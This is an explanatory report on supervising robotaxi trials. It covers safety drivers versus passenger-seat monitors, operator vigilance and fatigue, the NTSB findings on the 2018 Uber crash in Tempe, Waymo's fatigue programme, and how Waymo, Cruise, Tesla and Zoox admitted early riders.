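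Koopman also wants the emergency stop and all takeover controls to meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electronic systems. This is especially important when the monitor has only one button. If the button sends its command through the computer that drives the car, one fault could disable both the computer and the button. Anyone judging such a service should ask whether the button still works when that computer freezes.

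The choice of vehicle can rule out a safety driver. Koopman suggests fitting a temporary driver's seat when testing cargo vehicles designed without one. A passenger car without a steering wheel, such as Tesla's Cybercab, would need a similar modification. The US road safety regulator was evaluating the Cybercab's rollout the day after the car began carrying passengers in Austin, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US safety regulator says it is evaluating Tesla’s Cybercab rollout*.

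J3018 doesn't cover people who supervise from outside the car. When SAE revised it, the committee thought too little was known about remote test driving to offer even preliminary guidance. AVSC (2026) has since published advice on training remote assistants, whose job is different from remote driving.

### Is the passenger seat a better test?

The main argument for putting the supervisor in the passenger seat is that safety drivers take over too readily. Stopping distances help explain why. A car that brakes comfortably at 3 m/s² from 30 mph has to begin 30 metres before the obstacle. A safety driver with a 1.5-second reaction time needs 33 metres to stop, even when braking hard. If the driver waits to see whether the car brakes at the 30-metre point and it doesn't, they will hit the obstacle at about 14 mph.

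Safety drivers have to act before they can be sure the system has failed, so some of their takeovers will be unnecessary. When the monitor has no wheel or pedals within reach, the system has to complete more manoeuvres itself, and the results are closer to those of driverless operation. The company also learns how its remote staff cope when nobody in the car can drive it away.

California's experience gives this argument some support. When the California DMV explained why it wanted to replace disengagement reports, it complained that companies were overreporting routine deactivations unrelated to safety. But AVSC points out that people also use "disengagement" for the end of a planned test or a driver's break, so the DMV's complaint is better evidence that the counts are unreliable than that safety drivers intervene too readily.

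The argument is weak because the monitor faces the same uncertainty with less effective controls. In the example, a monitor with the gentler stop needs to begin reacting 50 metres from the obstacle, well before the system would normally start to brake. The monitor must therefore either stop the car more readily than a driver would or accept a greater chance of a crash. Removing the pedals yields more evidence only if the monitor holds off on stopping the car, which exposes riders and other road users to the extra risk.

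A company can get much of the same evidence with someone in the driver's seat. It can tell safety drivers not to take over for minor awkwardness, such as a slow turn, and use simulation to estimate what would have happened without the remaining takeovers. It can also practise remote recovery while a driver sits ready to help.

Critics of Tesla argue that it chose the passenger seat for appearances. Electrek (2025) called the choice "purely for optics," and The Autopian's *Why Are Tesla Robotaxi Safety Drivers Sitting In The Wrong Seat?* called it theatre. Outsiders cannot see Tesla's motives, but the critics' safety argument doesn't depend on them, since a person in the driver's seat has more ways to correct an error. Electrek later accepted that the passenger seat hadn't added much risk while the cars stayed on slower streets.

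Before moving its safety drivers to the passenger seat, a company should check which controls they have needed. Suppose it finds 100 takeovers in their logs that prevented a likely crash or got a car out of danger. If 70 needed only braking, 20 needed steering and 10 needed the driver to move a stopped car, a monitor with only a stop button would have lacked the right control in 30 of them. In the other 70, the button would have worked only if it could stop the car in time.

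## Keeping the supervisor attentive

A safety driver has the controls to correct almost any mistake the car makes, but has to notice it first. Mistakes rarely happen, and people are bad at staying alert for rare events.

### How attention fades

People get worse at spotting rare events the longer they keep watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They can also monitor a machine poorly because it usually works, which is called automation complacency. Rest can help with the first, but a well-rested operator can still be complacent.

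Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh ran the classic experiment on complacency in 1993. Volunteers on a simplified flight simulator tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults. Sometimes the automation failed, and the volunteers had to catch the fault themselves. They caught about 33% of these failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low every ten minutes. Volunteers whose only task was to monitor the automation caught nearly all of its failures.

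The automation in that experiment failed far more often than a robotaxi does, so the percentages don't carry over to the road, though the pattern probably does. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviewed this and later research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It concluded that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures, and worse at detecting them when they are rare.

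*Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues) describes a test in 2012 and 2013, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project. Google employees who had not worked on the system supervised it on freeways after two hours of training. They knew the company was monitoring them, but some used their phones and some fell asleep at the wheel. Incautious behaviour appeared in 11% of sessions under 15 minutes and in 66% of those over 30 minutes. By the end, every participant had shown clear inattention. These results were one reason the company moved from driver assistance to Level 4 automation.

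The gap between 11% and 66% overstates how quickly attention declined, because longer sessions also allow more time for a lapse. Suppose the short sessions averaged 10 minutes and the long ones 45. If the chance of a lapse were the same in every minute, 11% in the short sessions would imply about 41% in the long ones. The remaining difference is consistent with fading attention, but it could have other causes because session lengths were not assigned at random.

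Recent experiments mostly concern Level 3 cars, whose drivers can do something else until the car alerts them to take over. *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021) tested 20 people in a Ford driving simulator. The researchers expected, based on earlier studies, that drivers with no other task would show signs of fatigue within as little as 15 minutes. *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (2024) based the conclusion in its title on recordings of drivers' brain activity on a test track. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) explored whether a conversational AI agent could counter this kind of fatigue during a drive of about 55 minutes.

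These experiments are only a partial guide to robotaxi testing. A Level 3 car prompts its driver to take over, but a safety operator often has to catch an error that the system has not detected. A company needs to know what share of those errors its trained operators miss, and experiments built around takeover requests cannot measure that.

### Why a better system can be harder to supervise

The rate of uncorrected errors is the rate of dangerous errors multiplied by the share the operator misses. The following numbers are invented.

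| Miles between dangerous errors | Errors per million miles | Share missed | Uncorrected errors per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| 25,000 | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The system in the third row is ten times better than the one in the first, but the operator misses ten times as large a share of its errors, so the public is no safer. The test in the second row is more dangerous than the one in the first, even though the system is better.

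An operator who covers 100 miles a shift would see a dangerous error about once every 100 shifts with the first system. With the third, it would be once every 1,000 shifts, or about four years of full-time work, so many operators would leave the job without ever seeing one.

Philip Koopman has made this argument in detail. *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) argues that a safety case for road testing must cover both the failures the company expects and how well human supervisors cope with failures of that kind and frequency. Koopman expects the most dangerous period to be the middle of a prototype's development, when failures are still common enough to hurt people but too rare to keep the operator alert. He therefore thinks companies should supervise their operators more strictly as a prototype matures, and that relaxing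 at this point is a mistake, though an intuitive one. His curves are hypothetical, like the table above, so a company can't use them to determine when it has reached that period.

Favaro and colleagues similarly criticise industry guidance that lets companies give less specialised training to people who test late-stage prototypes. These testers may need less technical knowledge, but they also have less to do, which increases the risk of fatigue and complacency.

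None of this justifies removing the operator early, because without an operator the system in the third row would have ten uncorrected errors per million miles instead of one.

The share of errors that operators miss is also hard to measure on the road. With the third system, the company would expect one missed error per million miles, and some would probably lead to crashes before it had seen enough of them to estimate a rate. It has to rely on indirect signs of attention, such as where operators look.

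### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with an automated driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing. The only person in the car was a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez.

The car was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop. Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times in automated mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and its inward-facing camera.

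| Seconds before impact | Speed | Automated driving system | Safety driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 mph | Nothing detected yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects Herzberg; system classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; does not expect her to enter the car's path | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Classes her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
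| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classes her as "other", partly in the lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classes her as a bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and holds off braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

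The system detected Herzberg early enough but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it treated her as a new object. The software also had no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

Uber had deliberately limited the car's emergency braking because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the system waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the safety driver could take over. It did not alert the driver when this delay began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash after the delay, the system would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but it would not brake hard to make the impact less severe.

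The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was also off. Its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and the car's brake module could not prioritise competing commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, which makes the result look better. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, restaged the crash on a track, a standard XC90 either missed the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

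Both forms of emergency braking were restricted or disabled, so the last protection was the driver's attention. Vasquez spent 34% of the time the car was moving, nearly 11 minutes, looking towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the first lap, on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip.

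The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It found no evidence that Vasquez was tired. She could also respond when the car prompted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, she took control three seconds after the system sounded an alert as it disengaged. In the crash, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

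### What Uber did about its operators

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, and the other sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then fitted a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, including Cruise, used two people.

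The NTSB found that going from two operators to one gave the remaining operator more to do and left no one else watching the road. A colleague would also have reminded the operator to focus on the job. An operator seems very unlikely to watch television for most of a trip with a co-worker in the next seat.

Uber banned phone use and filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. From April 2017 to February 2018, these checks identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, of whom Uber fired nine and retrained the rest. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

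The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her. It also listed contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it attributed to a poor safety culture
- Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement
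- insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department

The board issued six recommendations. It asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to require safety self-assessments from companies testing on public roads, and to check whether their safeguards, including operator monitoring, were adequate. It asked Arizona to require a plan for managing operator inattention and to have experts evaluate each application before the state granted a permit. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to urge other states to do the same, and Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

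When Uber resumed testing in Pittsburgh in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and stopped delaying its own system's emergency braking. It limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

The criminal case ended in July 2023, when Vasquez, who had been charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. Vasquez's lawyers argued that the company shared the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

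The defence also disputed what she was looking at. It said the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, and she was reading an Uber messaging program on a work phone on her knee. The NTSB placed the personal phone at the bottom of the console, where she kept looking, though the phone was out of the camera's view. If the defence was right, the distraction came partly from Uber's own tools. In both accounts her eyes were off the road, and a working system of oversight should have caught that.

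### Shift limits and breaks

Before the crash, Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving, with a mandatory break after at most four and a half hours. Afterwards it cut time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a mandatory break after two. The new break rule is close to the one AVSC suggests.

Neither rule would have prevented the Tempe crash, since Vasquez had been driving for only about 45 minutes. Limits on hours are aimed mainly at sleepiness. Favaro and colleagues cite a consensus among fatigue researchers that fatigue contributes to 15% to 20% of transport crashes, so the limits are worth having. But the early Waymo test suggests that monotony can affect an operator well within two hours.

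Two qualified safety drivers could swap seats every half-hour, which would shorten each spell of monitoring without ending the trip. They would need somewhere safe to stop for each swap. They would also still need proper breaks, because the person in the passenger seat would still be working.

### Second crew members

The NTSB and Waymo appear to disagree about the value of a second safety operator. The NTSB treats the second operator as an important layer of protection, while Favaro and colleagues at Waymo report that a second operator is not enough to guard against fatigue.

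One of Waymo's reasons is that the second person sits beside the driver and faces forward, so they cannot see the driver's face clearly. They may also be busy with other tasks or struggle to stay alert themselves. Waymo's specialists also took pride in not looking tired in front of a colleague and were reluctant to report people they liked. Some timed their extra breaks to suit their partner. Others paid less attention to their own fatigue because they assumed their partner would speak up.

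The two positions are compatible if the second person is better at preventing some lapses than others. A colleague would almost certainly notice the operator watching a television show but could easily miss drooping eyelids. A company that drops the second person therefore needs another way to prevent both distraction and drowsiness, and the simpler tablet that Uber used instead prevents neither.

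### Cameras and recordings

An inward-facing camera can warn the driver immediately or give a supervisor something to review later. After the crash, Uber installed a system that chimed and sent a report to the driver's supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds.

If Vasquez's car had had such a system, set to chime after three seconds, it would have sounded about three seconds before impact, since her last look down began about six seconds before impact. By the NTSB's figures, she would have needed to be braking fully about two seconds before impact to stop in time. She would have had about one second to look up, see Herzberg and brake hard. That is probably too little, although even late braking would have slowed the car.

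The report to the supervisor would have been more useful. Seven of her looks in the last few minutes lasted at least three seconds, and the 26.5-second look came more than 23 minutes before the crash. A supervisor could have called her and ended the trip, but only if they were watching the alerts as they arrived instead of opening them the next morning.

Cameras are much better at detecting phone use than a wandering mind. Favaro and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies should assess whether drivers understand the need to act, because drivers can look at a hazard or hold the wheel without understanding this. Favaro told Axios in *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that cameras can help but technology alone is not the solution.

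Reviewing recordings works best when the company picks them at random. Suppose an operator uses a phone on one shift in ten, and a reviewer who watches the recording always spots it. Reviewing one random shift a month would give about a 47% chance of catching the operator within six months, and reviewing one a week would raise that to about 94%. If the company waits for a colleague's report, as Uber usually did, it may never catch an operator who works alone.

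### Waymo's fatigue programme

Favaro and colleagues published Waymo's framework in August 2022. It has 20 countermeasures, in five groups, for use before, during and after a drive. Waymo's specialists work for outside contractors, so much of the framework consists of recommendations to those employers.

New specialists first learn to recognise the causes and signs of fatigue, then begin road work with a partner. They must pass an assessment before they supervise a car alone, and Waymo allows solo supervision only for certain software releases. Favaro and colleagues recommend that employers reassess anyone who has frequent or severe fatigue events before letting them work alone.

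The second group covers awareness and reporting. Specialists fill in a short survey when they start or resume supervising a car. They rate their sleepiness over the previous five minutes on the nine-point Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from extremely alert to extremely sleepy. A specialist who reports 6 ("some signs of sleepiness") or higher should consider an extra break and then complete the survey again. If the break has not helped, their supervisor can step in.

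The survey is cheap, and over time it can show which shifts and routines leave people tired. But it depends on people knowing they are tired and admitting it. Favaro and colleagues acknowledge that vigilance can drop well before a person feels sleepy. They advise employers not to use the scores to judge performance, which should make honest answers more likely. A specialist who worries about losing shifts may still choose 5.

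The third group, real-time vigilance assessment, combines automated monitoring with human observers who rate signs of drowsiness. It covers some of what the survey misses, including people who do not realise how tired they are.

Supplemental engagement means giving the specialist notifications or small tasks in the car to keep them involved. In the Parasuraman experiment, people with other tasks to perform missed more of the automation's failures, which suggests some caution. A task that takes the specialist's eyes off the road could cause the inattention it is meant to prevent. A spoken exchange at a quiet moment seems safer than anything on a screen, but the company should test whether it helps specialists detect hazards as well as feel more alert.

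The last group, adaptive scheduling, covers shift rotation, rest periods, flexible breaks and moving tasks between people. Employers can use it to act on survey and monitoring results, for example by moving a tired specialist off supervision for the rest of a shift.

Waymo designed most of these measures for unintentional lapses, such as drowsiness. It would need rules, cameras and discipline to deal with a supervisor who chooses to watch a show on a phone. Fatigue surveys alone would do little to prevent another crash like the one in Tempe.

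### What outsiders can verify

A published framework describes what a company thinks it should do. Anyone judging a rollout also needs evidence that the company does it on an ordinary night shift, and most of that evidence is in the company's records.

| Measure | What an outsider can check | What to request from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Shift limits and breaks | The written rule, if published | Hours actually worked and breaks missed |
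| Second crew member | How many people are in the front seats | Each person's duties, and when one may work alone |
| Inward cameras | Sometimes, whether a camera is fitted | Alerts per 1,000 hours, and how quickly a supervisor responds |
| Alertness checks | The method, if published | Completion rates, and what happens after a poor score |
| Review of recordings | Very little | The share reviewed, how staff choose them, and violations found |

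A count of violations is hard to interpret without the number of recordings reviewed. Uber told the NTSB that managers did random spot-checks, but it could not document how often, because it kept records only when a check found an infraction. Its 18 violations could have come from 20 checks or from 2,000, so they don't show how often operators broke the rules when unsupervised.

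## Admitting employees, invited riders and the public

A company learns things from passengers that it can't learn from test drivers alone, such as where people want to get out and what they do when the car stops somewhere awkward. How much it learns depends partly on whether the passengers are employees, invited riders or members of the public.

### What each group adds

Employees are the easiest passengers to manage because a company can brief them on the day's known faults, specify the format of their reports and cancel their rides at short notice. An engineer in the back seat may also recognise that the car misjudged a cyclist's path, where another passenger would notice only a jolt.

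Employees' knowledge is also a drawback, because they may avoid pick-up points they know are bad. Some may find it awkward to refuse a ride or criticise a colleague's work. They may also break the rules, as Google found in its early freeway tests.

After employees, companies often admit friends and relatives. Zoox's cars drove around San Francisco for nearly a year before anyone outside these groups could hail one, according to Korosec's *Zoox to begin offering robotaxi rides to public in San Francisco* (2025).

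Invited riders take trips the company did not plan. Waymo (2018) reported that its first outside riders wanted to be dropped off close to the right shop door so they would not have to carry groceries down a hot Arizona street. They left sunglasses behind and asked how to play their own music. Some fell asleep, so Waymo had to work out how a car should wake them gently.

When a robotaxi service opens to the public, it carries riders nobody has screened. Some will be drunk, and some will walk away and leave a door open, which can stop the car from moving, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Rules*. Public demand can also expose problems that a small invited group is unlikely to reveal. For example, a pick-up point that works for one car at a time may fail when a concert ends and 20 people order cars at once.

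### Programmes at four companies

The table shows the terms for the first riders from outside each company. Waymo has two rows because it ran separate programmes in Phoenix and San Francisco.

| Programme | How the company chose riders | Safety operator aboard | Fare | Could riders publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix, April 2017 | From applicants, by their trips and commitment | Yes | Free | No |
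| Waymo, San Francisco, August 2021 | From applicants | Yes | Free | No |
| Cruise, San Francisco, February 2022 | From a waitlist and employees' nominations | No | Free | Yes |
| Tesla, Austin, June 2025 | By invitation, mostly to supporters | Yes, a safety monitor | $4.20 | Yes, with some restrictions |
| Zoox, San Francisco, November 2025 | From a waitlist, by location and available cars | No | Free | Unclear |

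Waymo began in Phoenix with a few residents and opened applications a month later. It planned to accept hundreds of people with varied transport needs (Waymo, 2017). They could ride at any hour of any day across an area about twice the size of San Francisco. The company favoured applicants who would commit to using its cars as their main transport, according to SiliconANGLE (2017).

By June 2018 the programme had more than 400 riders, from households with members aged 9 to 69. That December some of them became the first customers of Waymo One, the company's commercial service, which still had trained drivers supervising. Waymo kept the early rider programme going so that a smaller group could try new features first, including driverless rides (Waymo, 2018). On 8 October 2020, nearly three and a half years after the first applications, the company opened driverless rides to all existing Waymo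 One customers, and to new ones over the following weeks.

Waymo followed a similar order in San Francisco. It carried employees from early 2021 and then recruited residents as "Trusted Testers" (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in San Francisco*, 2021). Rides were free (Tech Brew, *Waymo officially expands to San Francisco, rolls out “Trusted Tester” program*, 2021). After six months, Waymo (2022) reported hundreds of testers. Verdict reported that the company hoped to serve anyone in the city within three years, which would be faster than in Phoenix.

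Cruise moved faster. It began driverless rides for employees in November 2021, with its president, Kyle Vogt, as the first passenger, according to All Global News' *Cruise Launches Driverless Robotaxi Service in San Francisco* (2021). Three months later it opened a waitlist to the public. A spokesperson told The Bold Italic that applicants gave the rough locations of their homes and workplaces, and that employees could also nominate people.

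Cruise restricted the service in other ways. The Robot Report (2022) put the permitted fleet at five cars. Engadget's *GM's Cruise now offers public driverless taxi rides in San Francisco* reported that rides ran only from 11 p.m. to 5 a.m., in parts of a few neighbourhoods. Vogt said the company was being careful because nobody had done this before in a major US city. In June 2022 California let Cruise charge for driverless rides, according to Liedtke (2022), in *GM’s Cruise can now charge for robotaxi rides in San Francisco*. (The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits the following year.)

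Zoox opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, but carried riders only between approved stops on and around the Strip. In San Francisco, it limited rides to "Zoox Explorers", whom it chose from a waitlist based on where they lived and how many cars Zoox had (Insurance Journal, *Amazon’s Zoox Launches Robotaxi Rides in San Francisco*, 2025).

A company may offer free rides because it is not yet allowed to charge. Zoox carried people free in Las Vegas for this reason, according to Fortune (2025). Gerut (2025) reported in *Amazon robotaxi service Zoox to start charging for rides in 2026* that the company expected to start charging early in 2026, but it did not do so until August. Free rides are also weak evidence of demand at full price.

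These timelines are hard to compare because the companies invited outside riders at different points in development. Waymo's first outside riders in both cities had a specialist in the car, while Cruise and Zoox waited until their cars could drive without one. Part of Waymo's long wait in Phoenix therefore covers a stage of testing that Cruise went through before inviting outside riders.

### Tesla's launch in Austin

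Tesla opened its service on 22 June 2025 with about ten cars and a flat fare of $4.20, according to Engadget's *Tesla’s first Robotaxi rides kick off in Austin, Texas* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Launches Long-Promised Robotaxi Service for Select Riders* (2025) described some of the first passengers as influencers "hand-picked for early access." Fortune reported that most of the riders had travelled to Austin for the event. They included Dan Ives, a financial analyst who recommended Tesla's shares and told clients that the rides exceeded his expectations.

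Tesla published no figures for the day, but the head of the programme posted a photograph of the company's command centre in which a screen showed 112 rides and 499 miles, or about 4.5 miles a ride. Service began two hours late, some waits were long, and one group had to look for their car on foot.

Tesla's invited riders posted hours of video showing trouble-free driving. Their videos also showed cars speeding, braking suddenly, driving over a kerb and letting people out in the middle of multi-lane roads, according to The Star's *Tesla's robotaxi peppered with driving mistakes in Texas tests* (2025). One car spent about six seconds in a lane for oncoming traffic.

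Electrek listed more faults from the videos, with timestamps. When one rider asked to get out early, the car tried to drop him off in a left-turn lane, and the problem took about a minute to sort out. Another car stopped in an intersection for about 55 seconds, partly blocking a lane. A third braked hard with no obstacle ahead, apparently because of sun glare.

Philip Koopman thought it was very early to have so many videos of poor driving, but Alain Kornhauser of Princeton University thought the car had handled the situations well. The videos couldn't settle the disagreement, because riders chose what to post and nobody outside Tesla knew how many similar events went unfilmed.

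### What an invitation does for safety

Restricting a service to invited riders can limit the number of trips, but only if the fleet could otherwise carry more people. If ten cars can each drive 100 miles a day, they can cover at most 1,000 miles, however many people have the app. Tesla's cars drove 499 miles on the first day, or about 50 miles each, so wider access might have doubled the total, but the size of the fleet would have kept it from going much higher.

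Halving the miles driven each day halves the company's daily risk, but the risk per mile stays the same because the car is no better at noticing a pedestrian.

Careful riders can prevent some incidents that have little to do with driving. They are probably less likely to open a door into a cyclist's path or grab the steering wheel. This benefit disappears once the service opens to the public, so a good safety record with invited riders may be partly due to the riders.

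The best safety argument for inviting riders is that it lets them agree to the risk. A company can explain what the car does badly, who is supervising it and how to stop it, and the rider can then refuse. Tesla's invitations at least disclosed the safety monitor and the limits on hours and weather. But meaningful consent depends on a good explanation, and riders could not judge the chance of a crash from the disclaimer in Tesla's terms. According to Slashdot, it warned that they might not reach their destinations or might experience "inconveniences, interruptions, or discomfort."

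Consent should cover privacy too. According to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*, the company collects cabin-camera and sound data by default from invited early riders and their guests. For other riders, the cabin camera and microphone are off unless needed. The extra recordings help engineers understand a complaint. But each of Tesla's first invitees could bring one adult guest, according to ArenaEV, and a guest may never have read the notice.

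Invitations also make a service easier to suspend, since a company can message a few dozen people and stop the same afternoon. The difference is practical more than legal, because Waymo's terms of service let it end any customer's access at any time without notice. A sudden stop is most disruptive for people who depend on the cars, and Waymo deliberately recruited such people in Phoenix. A company that does the same should arrange other transport for them in advance.

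### People who never agreed

Pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers don't sign an agreement to take part. On a 4.5-mile trip through a city, a robotaxi passes many more people than it carries, and most of those it passes won't know that it is part of a trial.

Other road users can be involved in a robotaxi crash even when the car has no passengers. In September 2025 a pedicab in a bike lane hit the side mirror of a Tesla robotaxi that was waiting at a red light. The car had a safety monitor but no passengers, according to EVwire. The robotaxi may well have done nothing wrong, since it was stationary.

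No company could get consent from everyone on a street, so elected officials and regulators have to act on the public's behalf. Smart Cities Dive reported that some Texas lawmakers, citing public safety and public trust, asked Tesla to delay its launch until a new state law on automated vehicles took effect on 1 September. Tesla launched ten weeks before that date.

The launch was still legal, and the lawmakers' request was not a vote by Austin's residents, but it shows how little influence bystanders had at this stage. Unlike riders, who could stay out of the car, cyclists who disliked the terms could only avoid the streets it used.

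### Why enthusiasts give misleading feedback

People who volunteer for a robotaxi trial probably like the technology more than other residents do, and Tesla's invited riders were an extreme case. Some ran channels about the company or owned its shares, so they had reasons to want the launch to succeed.

Rob Maurer, a former Tesla podcaster, was in a car that briefly entered an oncoming lane. He told viewers that this "wasn't a safety issue" because no other vehicles were in sight, though he said the driver behind had honked. In July another enthusiast, Joe Tegtmeyer, called a 42-minute ride "almost perfect" even though the safety operator had to intervene at a railway crossing (Fortune, 2025).

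According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Test Rides Require Human Intervention After AI Driving Errors* (2025), Business Insider's reporters took five rides that month and described three interventions, one of them when a car went the wrong way down a one-way street. Five rides are far too few to estimate an intervention rate. The reporters also called the rides impressive, so the difference is more in how much weight they gave to the mistakes than in how much they enjoyed the rides.

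This kind of bias affects riders' opinions much more than their footage. Maurer played down the error in his commentary, but his camera recorded it. Enthusiasts may also find faults that other riders would miss, because they try every feature. Two of the faults on Electrek's list appeared when riders asked to be let out early.

A company that relies on ratings has a more serious problem. Suppose its cars brake sharply on 50 of every 1,000 rides. If enthusiasts report one in five of these events, the company receives 10 complaints. If ordinary riders report three in five, it receives 30. Complaints therefore triple when the service opens to the public, although the driving has not changed. If engineers had fixed half the sharp braking at the same time, complaints would still rise from 10 to 15. The company can avoid this confusion by counting sharp braking in the cars' logs and using complaints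 to learn which events bother people.

The choice of riders also skews the kinds of trips taken. Visitors who had come to Austin to film a launch had no routine trips to make there, such as school runs or weekly shopping, and two of the livestreamed rides lasted five and three minutes. Waymo's Phoenix riders commuted, took children to activities and went out at night. They were also volunteers, and Waymo noted that many applicants hoped for safer streets, but engineers could learn much more about everyday use from their trips.

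The companies have reasonable grounds for choosing riders. Waymo wanted people with different needs who would work directly with its product and research teams. Cruise and Zoox did not have enough cars for everyone who signed up. Fortune suggested that Tesla invited friendly influencers to its launch partly to minimise risk, though Tesla did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. Inviting friendly riders reduces the risk to a company's reputation more than the risk to people on the road.

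### What riders may say

Waymo chose riders who were fairly useful to its engineers, then stopped them from talking. Its early riders signed non-disclosure agreements that barred them from telling the press or anyone else how the system performed, according to SlashGear's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Service Opens Up For Public Rides* (2020). The company lifted the restriction for Waymo One customers in December 2018, according to a press report quoted in a forum post, Nth Circle's *Day One for Waymo One?*

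Those customers still had a driver in the car. Only the early riders, who were still bound by the agreement, could take driverless rides. Waymo (2020) put driverless rides at 5% to 10% of its total that year. Until October 2020, then, riders could talk freely about supervised trips but not about the driverless ones, which outsiders had most reason to ask about.

Waymo presented its later San Francisco programme as research. It asked testers for honest and complete feedback, according to Intelligent Transport's *Waymo to launch “Trusted Tester” programme in San Francisco* (2021). In Reuters' *Google self-driving spinoff Waymo begins testing with public in San Francisco* (2021), a spokesperson described giving feedback as part of the testers' responsibilities. Confidentiality fits that purpose, since riders were trying unfinished features and may be franker when nobody outside the company will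 read their comments. Waymo may also have wanted to manage perceptions and avoid bad publicity, a less generous explanation given in SlashGear's *Waymo Expands Autonomous Ride Service To San Francisco*.

A non-disclosure agreement also weakens the consent of later riders, because they can't learn what earlier riders experienced. It has less effect on bystanders, who can still film a car from the pavement, or on official crash reports. In 2020 Waymo published its own crash data, which included miles driven and so were more useful for estimating risk than riders' videos would have been.

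Cruise did not require people on its waitlist to sign such an agreement. Tesla allowed photographs and videos from the start, but it could end access for anyone who posted content showing rule-breaking or misuse, according to Electrek's *Tesla releases details about ‘Robotaxi’ launch*. This rule did not ban criticism, but riders might still hesitate to post a video of themselves testing the stop button if Tesla could call it misuse.

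In a later version of its rules, Tesla also prohibits equipment intended to record or measure any feature of the car. Its example is about obtaining confidential information, but the wording is broad enough that it might also prevent riders from using a device to log how hard the car brakes, even though they could still film a sudden stop.

Even so, Tesla's openness had a clear effect. The US road safety regulator contacted the company about the videos within a day of the launch, which would have been much less likely if riders had signed Waymo's agreement. The videos were not a complete record, however. The public learned of three early crashes from Tesla's own crash reports, according to Gitlin (2025), in *Three crashes in the first day?*

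### What studies of riders have found

Independent research avoids some of these problems, though the samples are small. In October and November 2025, Deng and He interviewed 18 people in China who had taken a robotaxi in the previous six months. The interviews averaged 56 minutes. The researchers recruited people through social media and participants' contacts, and also took 22 rides themselves in three cities.

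Riders tried the cars because of low fares, curiosity and friends' recommendations. They liked the consistent driving and feeling that they had a private space. They complained about overcautious driving, fixed pick-up points, dirty cars and not knowing what to do in an emergency. Some felt anxious without a driver, while others thought the cars were safer than human drivers because the cars obeyed the law.

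The emergency finding is the most useful for someone running a rollout, because even some paying customers of established services did not know how to get help. A company can test this before opening to the public by asking invited riders, without warning, to show how they would stop the car and contact staff.

The participants were all between 19 and 29 and had chosen to ride, so the study can't show how older passengers react or why other people refuse. Participants had taken anywhere from one ride to more than 100, so the results mix first impressions with settled habits.

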